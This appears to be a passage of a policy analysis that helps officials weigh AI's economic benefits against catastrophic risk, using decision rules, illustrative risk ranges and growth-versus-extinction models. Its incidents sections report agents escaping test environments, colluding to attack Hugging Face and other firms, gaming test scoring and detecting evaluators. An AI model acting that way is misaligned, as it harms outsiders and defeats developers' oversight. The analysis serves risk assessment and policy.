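| Drug research includes reading papers and planning experiments | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| AI must work without a person checking each result | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Both of the last two | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Relins and Birks recommend that officials treat a system as general-purpose if a general model performs any step in it, and OpenEvidence would probably count. Officials should use this rule here instead of the supplier's label because they want to know what would be lost if general models disappeared.

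Dropping human checks makes the biggest difference to which tasks need a more capable model. Paperwork, software and doctors' answers would all need one, because current models make mistakes that somebody has to catch. Code that passes automatic tests is often still unfit for use, according to a 2025 study that Relins and Birks cite. Existing models would still be enough for finding flaws in networks, because engineers can often confirm a flaw by reproducing it automatically. A minister who promises large staff savings is usually assuming light checking, and therefore better models than the government can buy today.

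The number of benefits is a poor measure of their value. Most of the monetary value in the OECD's productivity estimates comes from existing general models, so halting further frontier development would preserve most of it, while banning current general models would not. Nobody has a credible estimate for the benefits that need more capable models, and their value could be very large.

Better use of existing models could also deliver some of the benefits that the table attributes to future models. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes a system in which a general model coordinates several specialised medical models and a clinician makes the final decision. In the paper's own experiments, this system matched or beat large medical models and cost much less to develop.

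### Tools and agents

Sorting benefits in this way assumes that a specialised tool will stay a tool. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, explained how this might work. Companies would supply many services instead of one general agent. One service might translate documents, another design a circuit and a third check the circuit for faults. Each would do a limited task with limited time and resources. People would choose the goals and combine the services, so no single system would need long-term aims of its own.

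Campaigners for specialised AI may like Drexler's picture, but he wasn't proposing a halt. He expected AI services to automate AI research too, and together these services could become as capable as a superintelligence. ControlAI's bill would ban some automation of AI research.

The usual reply comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a critique of earlier proposals of this kind by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He argued that agents are more useful for two reasons. First, a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act, so a firm that lets software act directly will be faster and cheaper. Second, agents can become more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to look at and which experiments and calculations to run can learn more from the same effort. If he is right, anyone who keeps AI as a tool will be at a disadvantage, and competitors will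 be tempted to use agents instead.

The market has so far moved as Gwern predicted, in business software and in drones. But Drexler was right that separate specialised services can remain useful. In protein design, for example, a general agent can call specialised programs.

If a hospital connected the Swedish scan reader to an agent that ordered biopsies and booked operating theatres, it might save more staff time, but it would then depend on a general model. A ministry official who was relying on the benefit being specialised would have to classify the whole system again, even though the scan reader had not changed.

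## Estimating the risk of catastrophe

Governments estimate most dangers by counting past cases, such as house fires or plane crashes. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so officials have no cases to count, and the absence of one so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 20% in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, there would still have been a 41% chance of avoiding one throughout. The models have also changed so much that even a longer safe record would be weak evidence about the safety of future models.

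The available evidence is indirect. It comes from tests of what models can do, incidents that stopped short of disaster, and expert judgements expressed as probabilities or scenarios.

### Capability tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests on frontier models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023, and a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without help was doubling every eight months.

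IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then have improved faster still. Over two years, doubling every eight months makes the tasks 8 times longer, while doubling every five months makes them 28 times longer. In April, the AI Security Institute also found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks.

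Tests of a model's abilities show what it can do under test conditions. They can understate the danger, because a criminal with better tools or more patience may get more out of the same model. They can also overstate it, because a simulated network may have nobody defending it. They also cannot measure how many people want to cause a catastrophe.

A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. When AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. AISI also can't test models that companies withhold. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI their new models, the second such refusal by Anthropic within a month.

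Biology has the clearest gap between test scores and practical help. According to the department's summary, AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the second claim with a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that were a safe substitute for some of the work needed to make a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

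Four of the 77 people with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that a model with high test scores doesn't necessarily make beginners competent in the laboratory. But it was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, and the models are now more than a year old.

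### Incidents and near misses

By December 2025, AISI had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful behaviour of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within eight months, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

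The OpenAI case was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their activity seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

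These incidents established some facts that tests could not. Agents left a leading developer's test environment, cooperated, and harmed outsiders whom nobody had told them to attack. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the later stages of a catastrophe, because none of the agents is known to have tried to seize lasting power, and people stopped them.

A few incidents are also not enough to estimate a rate. Aviation regulators can compare near misses with the number of flights, but AI companies don't publish how many times they run their agents. Ten escapes in ten thousand runs would be far more worrying than ten in ten million. Companies also choose what to disclose, so reported incidents could rise because there are more escapes or because companies are more open about them.

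Evidence on misuse has the same weakness. In November, a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, though payments continued and there was no evidence that the attackers took personal data. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports the prime minister's view that the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without the numbers or a fixed definition of "AI-assisted", outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

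The United States offers a more careful example. AI companies recently told the government that their models had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. On 2 December, three US agencies concluded that these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" but still urged faster upgrades, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Officials should report incidents this way, describing the present danger without ruling out a future one.

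### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The most prominent British warning came on 29 November from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They had doubts about its central claim, that capabilities could outpace oversight. In the passages quoted by LBC, they were also "highly uncertain" about how far AI companies will get in using AI to build their next models, including whether AI could ever do this without people.

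Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarises the evidence behind the warning. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs agents that do the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) fears that agents will produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to use AI to check AI, and undetected mistakes could affect the next generation of models. Its *Technical primer*, published with the letter, adds that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and test safeguards.

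There are reasons for caution, several of which AISI acknowledges. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. Many of the figures also come from AI companies' own assessments, and these companies benefit from looking productive. Agent hours are a poor measure of research, just as extra code was a poor measure of finished software.

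The letter is good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work at leading companies and that the government's own experts are worried. Its key sentence uses "could" and gives no probability, so a minister who told Parliament that AISI "expects" people to lose control would be misquoting it.

### Surveys and scenarios

The largest survey of AI researchers produced the figure that campaigners quote most often. In 2023, Grace and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% when the question specified that this would happen because people couldn't control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so either the wording of the question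 affected the answers or the two groups differed by chance.

Forecasters with a good record on other subjects are less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster" put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Neither group foresaw the pace of progress. AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%.

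Individual estimates are even harder to use. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%. Gaydio, a British radio station, reports that he also called the risk from present models low. The two statements are consistent because he was worried about future superintelligence. The 10% figure is meaningless to an official without the event and time period it refers to.

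Companies' actions can be more informative than their leaders' statements. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive said on 30 November that the company would delay the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve safeguards. Because a delay could let close competitors get ahead, it suggests that the fear is sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

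Scenarios let governments plan for a catastrophe without first estimating its probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND and drafted largely by language models under human direction, compares AI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario can reveal, for example, that nobody has the authority to shut down a data centre, but it can't show how likely the emergency is. Detail even misleads readers about that likelihood, because each added event makes a story more vivid but less probable.

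Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose in advance the observations that would make them reconsider their approach. One of their examples is AI "substantially" automating more than 50% of AI research. Such a trigger is hard to write, as Anthropic's figures show. Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, but according to Inc. Russia, AI played a substantial part in over 90% of the research. Depending on what "substantially" means, the trigger may already have been met or may be some way off.

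### What scientists agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, is the closest thing to a scientific consensus. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. They agree that general-purpose models have improved quickly but unevenly, so a model may solve hard mathematics and fail at something simple. They also agree that safeguards are getting better but people can still get round them, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

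The experts disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and how likely humans are to lose control of AI. They judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause loss of control, though some relevant abilities were improving. It is also uncertain how much AI raises the actual risk of a biological attack, because an attacker needs more than knowledge.

The 2025 edition called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may turn out to be useless, while waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition came out before the July attack, but it remains the best starting point for an official because it sets out the disagreements instead of averaging them into a number.

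### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of the case for expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes can be fatal.

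They therefore argue that an AI system becomes dangerous through the power people give it, which is different from its ability to solve problems. Companies will have to test AI on less important work before letting it run something important, and a system that misbehaves will usually fail at that stage. So they regard catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues harmful aims of its own, as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They would rather make society resilient, with better cyber defences and disease monitoring, than restrict models, because they think restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies.

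*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a probability estimate needs support from past cases, a well-tested theory or forecasters with a record on similar questions. It argues that estimates of the risk of extinction by AI have none of this support and are therefore guesses expressed as numbers.

In a September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. That November, they wrote an article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes AI that automates AI research and may destroy humanity. Both sides agreed that AI far more capable than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the next few years, but they still disagree about whether that is likely.

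Several findings from 2026 support the sceptics. Large firms are using more AI agents without reporting more profit, which is consistent with slow adoption. The novice trial suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough to make a weapon. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack, as a resilient organisation should.

But the attack also exposed a weakness in the normal-technology argument. The agents were still inside the developer's own test system and had not earned trust on less important work. Slow adoption by customers gives no protection at that stage. According to AISI's letter, companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release, which adds to the concern. The normal-technology view seems a good guide to how fast AI will change hospitals and offices, and a fair guide to the risk of misuse by beginners. It is less convincing about risks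 that arise inside AI laboratories, where adoption is already fast.

### Biological design tools

A policy that restricts only frontier AI would leave biological design tools, a possible source of catastrophe, largely unrestricted. These tools help scientists make vaccines and medicines, but a skilled user who meant harm could use them to design a pathogen or toxin.

In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies judged that existing AI tools could help design simple biological molecules but could not design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data didn't exist. They also stressed that anyone with a design still has to make and test it. Later that year, scientists in California used the Evo AI models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, and the scientists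 started from a well-studied natural virus. Even so, the result showed that AI's ability to design viruses was advancing within months of the assessment.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe assessed 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the highest category for potential misuse, and eight of those were completely open for anyone to download and change. A high rating doesn't show that an attack is likely, and an expert may gain little from a tool that speeds up work they could already do.

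For now, these specialised tools probably increase the danger from trained groups more than the danger from lone beginners. That could change if general-purpose agents learn to operate them well, as they are already starting to do in protein design. A beginner could then describe a goal in plain English and rely on the agent's expertise. Officials should therefore test agents and specialised tools together as well as separately.

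### Writing the estimate as a range

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single figure for the risk would suggest knowledge nobody has. But even without a number, a minister who acts, or declines to act, is assuming something about the risk. It is better to state that assumption as a range, broken down by pathway to catastrophe, so that others can see which part they dispute.

Suppose an official had estimated the chance of catastrophe through loss of control in December 2025. The numbers in the next two tables are illustrative and don't come from any study. The estimate for each step assumes that the steps above it have happened.

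| Step, over ten years | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a model able to evade its developer's controls | 10% | 60% |
| Such a model acts against its operators on a large scale | 5% | 30% |
| People fail to stop it before it causes a catastrophe | 2% | 30% |
| All three (multiplied together) | 0.01% | 5.4% |

The top of the range is 540 times the bottom, but the table still shows where research would help most. The official is least sure whether people could stop the model, so realistic shutdown drills might narrow the range more than another survey would.

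The July attack should have changed the estimate. Agents had acted against outsiders on a large scale, so the official might raise the low figure for the second step from 5% to 10%. Hugging Face had contained them, so the official might lower the high figure for the third step from 30% to 25%. These changes would make the range 0.02–4.5%. A second official who gave more weight to OpenAI's week-long failure to notice would keep the third step's high figure at 30%, and the two could then debate that number instead of AI in general.

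| Pathway | Chance in ten years (illustrative) | Observation that would raise it | Observation that would lower it | Would a halt to frontier development reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.02–4.5% | An agent keeps running outside a laboratory for weeks despite efforts to stop it | Staff quickly detect and stop capable agents in repeated surprise drills | Yes, greatly |
| Beginners make a pathogen with a general model | 0.01–1% | A new trial finds that current models make beginners far more successful | A larger trial again finds little difference | Partly, since existing models remain |
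| A trained group uses a biological design tool | 0.01–1% | Independent experts find that a tool removes a major obstacle to making a weapon | All major DNA suppliers check orders and customers effectively | Hardly |
| A cyberattack shuts down essential services and causes mass deaths | 0.01–0.5% | AI-enabled attacks shut down hospitals or power for days | Operators restore services quickly in realistic exercises | Partly |
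| Pathways nobody has listed | 0.01–1% | An incident fits none of the rows above | No single observation | Unknown |

An official has to keep the rows from overlapping, so an agent that operates a biological design tool for a beginner should go in only one. Because the probabilities are small, adding the rows gives a reasonable total, here 0.06–8%. The range should include a date and the name of the person responsible for it, who revises it whenever one of the listed observations occurs.

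The last column matters because a restriction can remove only part of the total risk. If a halt to frontier development removed all the risk in the loss-of-control row and no other risk, the total would fall to 0.04–3.5%. An official considering a halt should weigh that reduction, rather than the full 0.06–8%, against the benefits the country would lose.

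## Weighing the benefits against the risk

An official who knows roughly how much risk a halt would remove and what the country would lose still needs a rule for comparing the two. Governments have at least four such rules, and different rules can lead to opposite decisions from the same figures.

### Four decision rules

Suppose a restriction on training frontier models would cost Britain £10 billion in lost output and reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people. An official's best guess is that the chance would fall by one percentage point, but anything from 0.1 to 2 points is plausible. Under the Treasury's appraisal guidance, departments put a money value on each death they expect to prevent. The transport department's figure for a road death is about £2 million.

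An official using expected value multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Cutting the chance of a million deaths by one percentage point prevents 10,000 deaths on average, worth £20 billion, so the restriction is worth twice its cost. Governments already appraise roads and vaccines this way, so they can compare AI with their other spending. But the result depends heavily on how much the restriction reduces the risk. A reduction of 0.1 points prevents only £2 billion of losses, while a reduction of 2 points prevents £40 billion. Expected value also treats a 1% chance of losing a million people as no worse than the certain loss of 10,000. Many people would disagree, because a country might never recover from the larger loss.

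Break-even analysis uses the same figures to work out how much the restriction must reduce the risk to justify its cost. At £2 million per life, £10 billion is the value of 5,000 lives, so the restriction is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a million deaths by more than 0.5 percentage points. For a decision about whether to allow a technology, the equivalent figure is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the expected benefit. The minister can judge whether the probability is above or below the break-even figure without estimating it exactly. Two advisers who disagree about the probability can also see whether their disagreement affects the decision. In this case it does, because 0.5 percentage points is within the official's range, so the minister still has to make a judgement.

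A fixed limit on tolerable risk applies however large the benefits are. Britain's Health and Safety Executive developed such limits for nuclear power and extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public living near a dangerous site. It asks for little more once the risk is below about 1 in a million. Between these two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Nuclear inspectors are stricter about large accidents, with a basic limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

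A fixed limit stops a government from sacrificing a few people for everyone else's prosperity, and a company knows the limit before it builds anything. But it is hard to prove that an AI system meets the limit, because nobody has failure rates for AI agents like those a nuclear engineer can combine for pumps and valves. Over ten years, the inspectors' limit for large accidents adds up to about 0.01%. Even the bottom of the illustrative range for loss of control, 0.02–4.5%, is twice that. A regulator who applied the limit literally would have to refuse every new frontier model until the evidence improved. That would be a ban in practice, and anyone who wants a ban should argue for it openly.

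An official who guards against the worst case ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, criticised broad versions of this idea in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that regulation creates its own dangers, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids regulation. A ban on frontier models, for example, might delay a medical treatment or leave hospitals with weaker cyber defences. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he defended a narrower version, in which guarding against the worst case can be reasonable if the outcome would be catastrophic, nobody can assign probabilities, and avoiding it doesn't require giving up too much or cause another catastrophe.

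The rule gives an odd result for the £10 billion restriction. The restriction makes the disaster less likely but doesn't rule it out, so both options have the same worst outcome, and the lives saved on average don't count under the rule. Winter and Bullock make the related complaint in *Radical Optionality* that precaution offers little guidance on what to regulate because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. Sunstein's conditions suit a cheap safeguard, such as cutting test environments off from the internet, better than a long halt that could have an enormous cost.

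Break-even analysis seems the best place to start for most restrictions, because it requires the fewest invented numbers. The main thing it leaves out is that ministers can often decide later.

### When a step cannot be undone

Delaying an irreversible step has value when the delay will bring useful information. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall the copies.

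Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and publishing it would be worth £20 billion if it is safe but cost £100 billion if it is dangerous. The expected value of publishing now is £8 billion (90% of £20 billion, minus 10% of £100 billion), so a government that required only a positive expected value would approve it. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit of a safe model to £18 billion. But if tests during that year were certain to reveal any danger, the government could allow publication only if the model was safe, and the expected value would rise to £16.2 billion. Waiting would still be better than publishing now if the tests had only a one-in-five chance of revealing the danger. If they had no chance of revealing it, waiting would only lose money. A ministry that asks for a pause should therefore say which tests it expects to finish in that time.

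*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, a new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every industry, but it may lead to a disaster. Nobody knows in advance whether it will. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's power, and some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back to the old one.

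Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. The paper's numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and, if one will, an average wait of 20 years. By the model's formula, the chance falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty. In the example, half of the industries using the technology when a disaster strikes cannot stop using it, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output.

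Under these assumptions, it is best to start with the industries where a disaster would do least harm and to add others as confidence grows. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption is slower in the second case because faster growth also makes a disaster more damaging, and the future gains are so large that a short delay barely reduces them. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

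In the model, firms left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, because they keep the extra output and bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this, but a government may not know enough to set it. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox. It lets industries with little potential for harm use the technology freely, but makes the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

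The sandbox resembles the proposal to promote specialised AI and restrict the frontier, but it separates uses rather than models. A general model might be legal in a translation agency but illegal in the control room of a power station. The sandbox is therefore a reasonable guide to risks that arise from use, but not to risks inside AI laboratories, such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. The paper's model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed regardless of how much they use the technology. The paper acknowledges that some early use is better if small trials teach more than waiting does, and that fast adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse.

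Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards works better in many situations than restricting them beforehand. This argument is strong for an AI that misreads medical scans, because its maker can compensate the patients, but weak for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed any company's assets and leave nobody to sue.

Winter and Bullock would keep options open in another way, by having governments build the staff, information and legal powers to regulate quickly while putting almost no burden on companies for now. They assume the benefits of very advanced AI will probably outweigh its risks. Their plan is inexpensive and useful under almost any view of the danger, but it doesn't stop a company from taking an irreversible step while the government is still preparing.

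### Growth against the risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) is the most direct attempt to weigh economic growth against the risk of extinction. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built two simple models to show which assumptions matter rather than give a final answer.

In the first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance that everybody dies. Society chooses how long to use the AI. To compare growth with lives, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption.

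Running the AI makes sense as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here the ratio is 10 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so society should start. As people get richer, each extra pound matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises. Society should stop running the AI when that value reaches 10 years of consumption.

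How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Society then stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. Both results assume a yearly risk of 1%. Jones also considers a risk of 2%, and calls both figures "completely made up". At 2%, the ratio falls to 5, and society shouldn't start at all, whether gamma is 1 or 2.

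In the second model, society takes the whole risk of extinction at once when it adopts AI. If it survives, consumption grows by 10% a year or, in the extreme case, immediately becomes infinite. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In the columns marked "longer lives", AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

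| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When welfare has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk. Longer life makes far more difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person can directly trade a risk of dying now for a chance of living much longer.

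But governments should be wary of relying on the columns that assume longer lives. Nobody has evidence that AI will double life expectancy, and specialised tools for drug research might provide some of the gain without frontier AI. The model also leaves out safety research, which could lower the risk before society takes it, and it treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people.

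A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to work out how long society should pause before using AI. In August 2025, an update reported a coding error in the post's table of the best pause lengths. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in some cases. A ministry that builds a model like this should have someone else check the code before ministers see the results.

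### A formula for the frontier decision

A minister faces a narrower choice than the society in these models does, because specialised AI can go ahead either way. A short formula describes the minister's choice.

Let average consumption today be 1, *a* be consumption with specialised AI alone, and *b* be the higher level with frontier AI as well. Suppose death has a welfare of zero and life has a welfare of 6 + ln(*c*), where *c* is consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. This corresponds to a gamma of 1, and the 6 is Jones's value of a year of life. Let *p* be the extra probability of extinction that frontier AI brings.

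Holding back gives a welfare of 6 + ln *a*. Going ahead gives 6 + ln *b* if people survive and zero if they don't, so its expected welfare is (1 − *p*)(6 + ln *b*). Going ahead is at least as good if

*p* ≤ (ln *b* − ln *a*) / (6 + ln *b*)

As an illustration, take the two ends of the OECD's range for British productivity growth and suppose that specialised AI alone would deliver the low end. Growth of 0.4% a year makes *a* 1.041 after ten years, and growth of 1.3% makes *b* 1.138. The top of the fraction is 0.089 and the bottom is 6.129, so the most risk worth accepting is about 1.5%.

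The alternative welfare formula, 7 − 1/*c*, has a ceiling of 7 and corresponds to a gamma of 2. It gives a year of life today the same value as the other formula does. The same steps give a limit of 1 − (7 − 1/*a*) / (7 − 1/*b*).

| Case | *a* | *b* | Limit with 6 + ln(*c*) | Limit with 7 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI gives the low end, frontier AI the high end | 1.041 | 1.138 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
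| Frontier AI doubles today's consumption | 1.041 | 2 | 9.8% | 7.1% |
| Existing general models already give most of the gain | 1.10 | 1.138 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| All of AI's benefits wrongly credited to the frontier | 1 | 1.138 | 2.1% | 2.0% |

Only the gains that depend on new frontier models count as benefits here. In the last row, the official credits those models with gains that the country would get without them, which makes too much risk look acceptable. The third row is probably the most realistic for a halt that leaves today's models on the market, because the OECD's figures mostly describe what those models can do. The gain in the second row is much larger than the published British estimates, but people who expect AI to automate research would think it too low.

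The choice between the two welfare formulas makes little difference when the gain is small, but the value placed on life matters more. At the lower British figure of £2 million, a year of life is worth about £50,000, or roughly twice what the average person consumes. Using this ratio of 2 instead of 6 raises the limit in the first row from 1.5% to 4.2%. An official who used the British figure without noticing this effect would recommend almost three times as much risk.

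Longer life has a large effect on the limit too. If frontier AI also made lives 10% longer, the limit in the first row would rise to about 10% under either formula. But if specialised AI could provide the same extra years, they would count on both sides of the comparison and the limit would return to its previous level. Claims about medical breakthroughs, like claims about growth, therefore need to be checked to see which kind of AI would deliver the benefits.

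A limit of 1.5% over ten years is about 0.15% a year, fifteen times the yearly risk that British safety regulators regard as intolerable for someone living near a dangerous site. An official who presents only the growth calculation would be asking the public to accept a risk that a factory could not lawfully impose on its neighbours.

The limit of 1.5% also falls inside the illustrative range for loss of control, so these numbers don't show whether the risk exceeds the limit. That range includes catastrophes that most people would survive, which should count for less in a formula about extinction.

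### What a year's delay must achieve

Ministers are more likely to face a proposal for a delay than for a permanent ban. Suppose a year's delay costs £38 billion, the Commons committee's high figure for the output that AI adds in one year. At £2 million a life, the delay has to prevent 19,000 deaths on average to break even. It would do so if it cut the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1.9 percentage points. For a disaster that kills all of Britain's roughly 69 million people, a cut of about 0.03 percentage points would be enough.

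The result depends on what the delay really costs:

| What the delay costs | Amount | Cut needed in the chance of a million deaths | Cut needed in the chance of losing the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's gain, which the country later makes up | £38bn | 1.9 points | 0.03 points |
| Only the gap between the committee's high and low cases | £26bn | 1.3 points | 0.02 points |
| The whole growth path starts a year late and never catches up | £400bn over ten years | 20 points | 0.3 points |

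In the third row, every later year's output is also one step behind, and the losses over a decade add up to about £400 billion before discounting. Whether the country catches up is therefore the most important economic question about a delay. It probably would if companies kept installing existing AI during the year and postponed only the training of new models. A delay that stopped hospitals and offices from adopting AI would cost much more.

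The delay itself has to cause the cut of 0.03 points, which may be harder than it sounds. If nobody improved safeguards during a year's delay, the danger might only arrive a year later, and a delay in Britain alone might do little about models trained abroad. The calculation also counts only British lives, although a disaster on this scale would probably kill people in other countries too.

Spending money can reduce risk, as can taking more time. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares the danger from AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP each year, depending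 on how well the spending works. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even without counting future generations.

For Britain, 1% of GDP is about £29 billion a year, several hundred times AISI's budget. If a life is valued at £2 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth £20,000 a person, or about half of GDP per head. A large increase therefore still looks justified. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Jones as saying the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". But nobody knows whether researchers could use £29 billion a year well, so a government would be wiser to increase the budget in stages and measure what each stage achieves.

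### Objections to the calculations

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to invented probabilities applies to all these calculations, and a result given to three decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. Break-even analysis helps only if the official also says how much the answer depends on the guess. If a restriction would be worthwhile at both ends of the plausible range, the exact figure hardly matters. If the answer changes within the range, the minister should tell Parliament that the decision was a judgement.

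Another worry, that a minute chance of an enormous loss could justify almost anything, applies only if officials count people who might be born later. If they count only people alive today, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all 8 billion comes to eight expected deaths, valued at £16 million using the British figure. If they also count future people, and 10,000 trillion could live, the same chance comes to 10 million expected deaths, valued at £20 trillion, or about seven times Britain's yearly output.

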